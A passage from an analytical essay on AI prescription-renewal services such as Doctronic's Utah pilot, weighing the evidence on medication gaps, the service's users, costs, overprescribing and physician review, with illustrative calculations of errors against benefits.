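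Sometimes a gap in medication is good for the patient. Scialli and colleagues report that in trials of drugs to suppress abnormal heart rhythms, patients who took the drug reliably had nearly three times the odds of dying compared with those who did not, though the estimate is imprecise. Flecainide, which Utah removed from Doctronic's list, is a drug of this type.

### How much of the problem is renewals

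Pavelle has given two descriptions of the share of the problem that Doctronic could solve. In March 2026, he said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* that the inability to get a prescription renewed was thought to account for about 30% of the avoidable cost. In August, he told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% came from "friction in the system", including patients who can't afford the medicine. Neither article gives a source. The difference matters because a cheap renewal doesn't make the drug cheaper.

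Patients mostly give other reasons for going without medicine. In a review of 79 studies cited by Scialli and colleagues, people who didn't fill a prescription worried about side effects or taking too many drugs, didn't think they needed the medicine, doubted it would work, or found it too expensive. In a survey of people aged 55 and over, nearly 17% of Americans reported skipping medicine because of cost, though Firlik writes that even making medicine free makes surprisingly little difference.

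Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, estimate that patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. A renewal service can't do much about either problem. The Utah Department of Commerce said when it announced the pilot that renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity, but most renewals presumably go through on time.

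Together, Pavelle's two numbers would mean that friction causes 37,500 American deaths a year, which is about equal to the model's estimate of deaths from all poor use of the three groups of drugs among people with coronary disease. The real figure for renewals alone is probably much smaller. Long gaps in taking some medicines are dangerous, so the second premise is true for some patients, but nobody has shown that expired prescriptions cause a large share of the harm.

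### Who uses these services

The third premise has the least evidence. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that renewal problems disproportionately affect poor, rural and older Americans, but this doesn't show that they use his app. In spring 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet and planned to measure effects on particular groups of patients later. It had only anecdotes from people who praised the service's range of languages, round-the-clock availability and immediate answers. The language support is the most promising sign that the app helps people whom ordinary clinics serve badly, although the accuracy studies mostly covered English speakers.

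Pavelle also reports strong interest from patients who had run out of medicine and waited days for a refill, and says repeat use is "off the charts". Patients evidently find the service convenient, but repeat users could equally be well-insured people who dislike phoning the surgery, so repeat use alone doesn't show that the service improves access to care.

The best published data on users come from Ningbo's capsule clinics. Li and colleagues report that 15.5% of users up to October 2022 were aged 60 or over, and attribute the low share to older people's difficulty with the technology. The share rose from 14.6% in 2020 to 17.5% in 2022, which is still low for the age group that needs the most prescriptions. The planners also wanted to serve islands and mountain villages, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clinics were still limited to urban communities, although some interviewees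 lived near one in a village.

Those interviews, from late 2021, give some idea of what patients value. A 50-year-old factory worker dropped in every day to check his blood pressure. A younger man liked the clinic because it felt more like a hospital than an app did. One woman said it was just as good as the local community hospital and another said it was more convenient, so both already had somewhere else to go. These are the views of a few people, nearly all of them users. Patients who distrust a service tend to avoid it, so the views of satisfied users don't show what patients in general would accept.

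Doctronic could settle much of this by asking patients before each renewal when their tablets will run out and what they would do without the service. The AI office's preferred policy on health records would also let it learn a little from patients who don't share a record because they have no previous doctor.

### What patients would otherwise get

The AI office defended prescription renewals based on limited records by pointing to emergency refills, hurried approvals in doctors' offices and telehealth companies that don't know the patient. These examples also weaken the claim that patients would otherwise get no care. According to the memo, only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict emergency refills to declared emergencies. In most other states, including Utah, a patient who runs out of an ordinary long-term medicine can often get more from a pharmacist.

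The gain from the app therefore depends on what each patient would have done without it.

| Without the app, the patient would have | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gone without the medicine | Treatment continues | The chance that stopping would have revealed a side effect |
| Got an emergency refill | Possibly a longer supply | A pharmacist who may know her |
| Had a request approved in a doctor's office | Speed | A prescriber with access to her record |
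| Seen a doctor | Time and travel | Examination, tests and conversation |

Emergency refills are meant to last only until the patient reaches a prescriber, but Doctronic can renew the same prescription several times in a row.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, makes a much stronger claim than the state does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* quotes him as calling the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" because it performs more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit. More checks could well prevent some errors, but no published study has compared harm to patients under the AI with harm under human doctors.

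### What patients pay

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch but no longer lists the fee. Becker's Hospital Review describes it as temporary, with insurance coverage or an annual membership as possible replacements. At that price, someone who renews five drugs every 90 days would pay about $80 a year in addition to the cost of the drugs. This is cheap compared with a doctor's visit, but many doctors' offices renew prescriptions for existing patients for free. The saving is largest for people who have no doctor or would have to pay for a visit themselves.

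For acne care, HealthDay (2026) lists prices of about $5 a month for Nolla's app, about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicine, and $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Neither the app's price nor the dermatologist's includes medicine.

| Route | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla with custom-mixed medicine | $55 | $660 |
| Two dermatologist visits at $150, generic cream at $20 a month | $170 | $540 |
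| Two dermatologist visits at $300, generic cream at $20 a month | $320 | $840 |

The $20 cream and the second visit are assumptions, and insurance would change all the totals. Even so, Nolla is clearly cheaper only at the start. Someone who can't pay $170 at once may still be better off with the app, which is a real gain in access. HealthDay notes that some of the drugs are available over the counter, so the cheapest option for some patients is to buy one directly from a pharmacy.

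### Missed visits and unnecessary medicine

Doctors object that patients who can renew a prescription without an appointment miss the blood pressure reading, the kidney test and the chance to mention a new symptom. Pavelle replies that the app limits consecutive renewals, escalates cases that show signs of poor follow-up and encourages patients to keep their own doctors. But Doctronic reports the renewal only to Surescripts, the prescription network, and leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. An automatic message to the doctor, with the patient's consent, would be an inexpensive improvement.

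This loss falls mainly on patients who would otherwise have seen their doctor, since patients without a doctor have no visit to miss. Patients who have a doctor therefore gain the least from the app and can lose the most, which is another reason to find out who uses it.

Easier renewal can also keep people on drugs they would be better off without. Scialli and colleagues argue that when patients stop a medicine, prescribers should treat it as a sign that the drug may be too expensive, cause side effects or seem useless to them. They add that drug companies profit from adherence, and cite a trade article that calls adherence "pharma's new golden goose". Co-author Fugh-Berman is a paid expert witness against drug companies, so she has an interest too, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. A chatbot that asks only about side effects and interactions may renew a drug the patient no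 longer needs.

Doctronic's software declined to handle 28% of requests in its first five months and escalated them. But the risk of overprescribing would still grow if the company expanded as it hopes. Pavelle has named strep throat and recurrent urinary infections as conditions that AI could prescribe for, and both are treated with antibiotics. Unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which can also infect people who never used the app.

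### Poorer and rural patients

N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, doesn't consider AI prescription renewal especially risky, and told Managed Healthcare Executive that he welcomes anything that stops people from losing their medicine for lack of an appointment. He would be less pleased if AI renewal became the default for people on Medicaid while wealthier patients kept their doctors and longer visits. He also asks whom the software serves if its maker sells it to insurers, who may care more about drug spending.

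Supporters can answer that two tiers of care already exist, and that strict rules would hurt poorer patients first. The AI office made a version of this argument when it warned that requiring full health records could exclude rural residents and people without a regular doctor. The argument works only if the software is an extra option and insurers and states keep paying for care from a clinician. Regulators could check this by tracking whether Medicaid patients who use the app still see a clinician as often as before.

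Some people also fear that software will take money from local staff. A small clinic that loses its simplest cases loses the income from them, but still has to treat the difficult ones and pay the same rent. The State of Utah lists "transition difficulties for rural systems" and the loss of trusted providers among the risks that people raised with it. Both are plausible, since one of Ping An's booths replaced a staffed infirmary.

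Governments now have to choose between funding AI and funding clinicians. A 2025 federal law set aside $50 billion over five years for rural health in the United States. States may spend it on AI and remote monitoring, or on recruiting clinicians who agree to stay for at least five years. Iowa, which ranks 44th among the states for its ratio of patients to physicians, agreed to fund hundreds of new training posts for doctors. Those doctors will take years to train, whereas software can be used at once, but they will also be able to provide physical care that software cannot, such as setting a broken wrist.

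Rural patients also need more than a prescription. An app can save a woman a two-hour drive to the doctor, but she still has to collect her tablets or wait for the post, and she needs a laboratory for her kidney test. Li and colleagues add that many remote areas lack good enough connections for telehealth. Ningbo's plan to put capsule clinics in villages as well as towns would address part of this problem, because the equipment and the medicine are in the same room.

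### How many errors would cancel the benefit

A rough calculation can weigh access against quality by comparing the hospital admissions caused by gaps in treatment with those caused by harmful errors, across 10,000 renewals. A gap here means a month without medicine, and a harmful error means renewing a drug that endangers the patient.

The number of gaps prevented depends on what users would have done otherwise. *Improving Refill Adherence in Medicare Patients* reports that about 32% of patients on Medicare's drug plan don't reliably take their diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol drugs. If friction explained 30% of these cases, it would affect about 10% of patients. The 30% looks too high, so suppose that half that share, 5% of renewals, prevent a gap, or 500 out of 10,000.

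The harm from a gap in medication can be estimated from a study of people with diabetes that Scialli and colleagues cite. Hospitals admitted 23.2% of those who took their drugs unreliably and 19.2% of those who took them reliably. If these figures cover a year and the unreliable group went without medicine for four months longer, each extra month corresponds to an increase of one percentage point in admissions. If the healthy adherer effect explains half of that increase, one month-long gap in 200 leads to an admission, and preventing 500 such gaps prevents 2.5 admissions.

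The last assumption is that one harmful error in 20 puts the patient in hospital. At that rate, 50 harmful errors per 10,000 renewals would cause 2.5 hospital admissions, which is enough to cancel the benefit. The other rows each change one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Gaps prevented | Admissions per gap | Admissions per harmful error | Harmful errors that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
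| None | 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Half of users would have had a gap | 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| Only 1% would have had a gap | 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Gaps last three days | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| No healthy adherer effect | 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 100 |
| Errors are mostly mild | 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 250 |
| Errors are very dangerous | 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5 | about 12 |

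The result depends on what users would have done without the app. If half of them would have gone a month without medicine, it would take 500 harmful errors to cancel the service's benefit. If only 5% would have gone without, and for just three days, five harmful errors would cancel it. The danger of the drug matters less than it appears to in the last row, because a drug that is dangerous to renew wrongly, such as an anticoagulant, is often dangerous to miss too.

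Doctronic's early results fall in the uncertain range. For about 3% of the renewals it recommended, or 300 per 10,000, neither physician endorsed the recommendation, but the company rated none of the disagreements it reported in the first three months above "minor-to-moderate" risk. If one in ten of those 300 were a harmful error, the rate would be 30 per 10,000, which passes in four rows of the table and fails in three. Showing that the rate is below 50 per 10,000 would take about 600 reviewed renewals with no harmful error, and showing that it is below 10 would take about 3,000.

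### What dropping prior review would add

The table compares the app with no app, but Utah is deciding whether physicians should keep reading renewals before release. Patients can already use Doctronic with that review in place, so most of the gain in access doesn't depend on reducing it.

Dropping prior review would help only patients who go without medicine because of the wait for review. If 20 patients in 10,000 each had a month-long gap, the original assumptions imply that those gaps would cause 0.1 admissions. If the software made 30 harmful errors and reviewers would have caught half, dropping review would let 15 more errors reach patients and add 0.75 admissions. Keeping review would therefore prevent a net 0.65 admissions.

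Physician review of renewals is also expensive. Reviewing 10,000 renewals at two minutes each takes 333 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $50,000, or $5 a renewal, which is more than Doctronic charged at launch. Each admission prevented would cost about $77,000, and a health system could probably prevent more admissions by spending the money on nurses who follow up blood pressure readings.

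The result changes if physicians read only the riskiest tenth of renewals beforehand. If the error rate stays the same but one harmful error in five leads to an admission, those 1,000 reviews would cost $5,000 and prevent about 0.3 admissions, or about $17,000 per admission prevented, before counting any harm from delay. Cost is therefore a better argument than access for lighter review, and it is much stronger for hay fever tablets than for anticoagulants.
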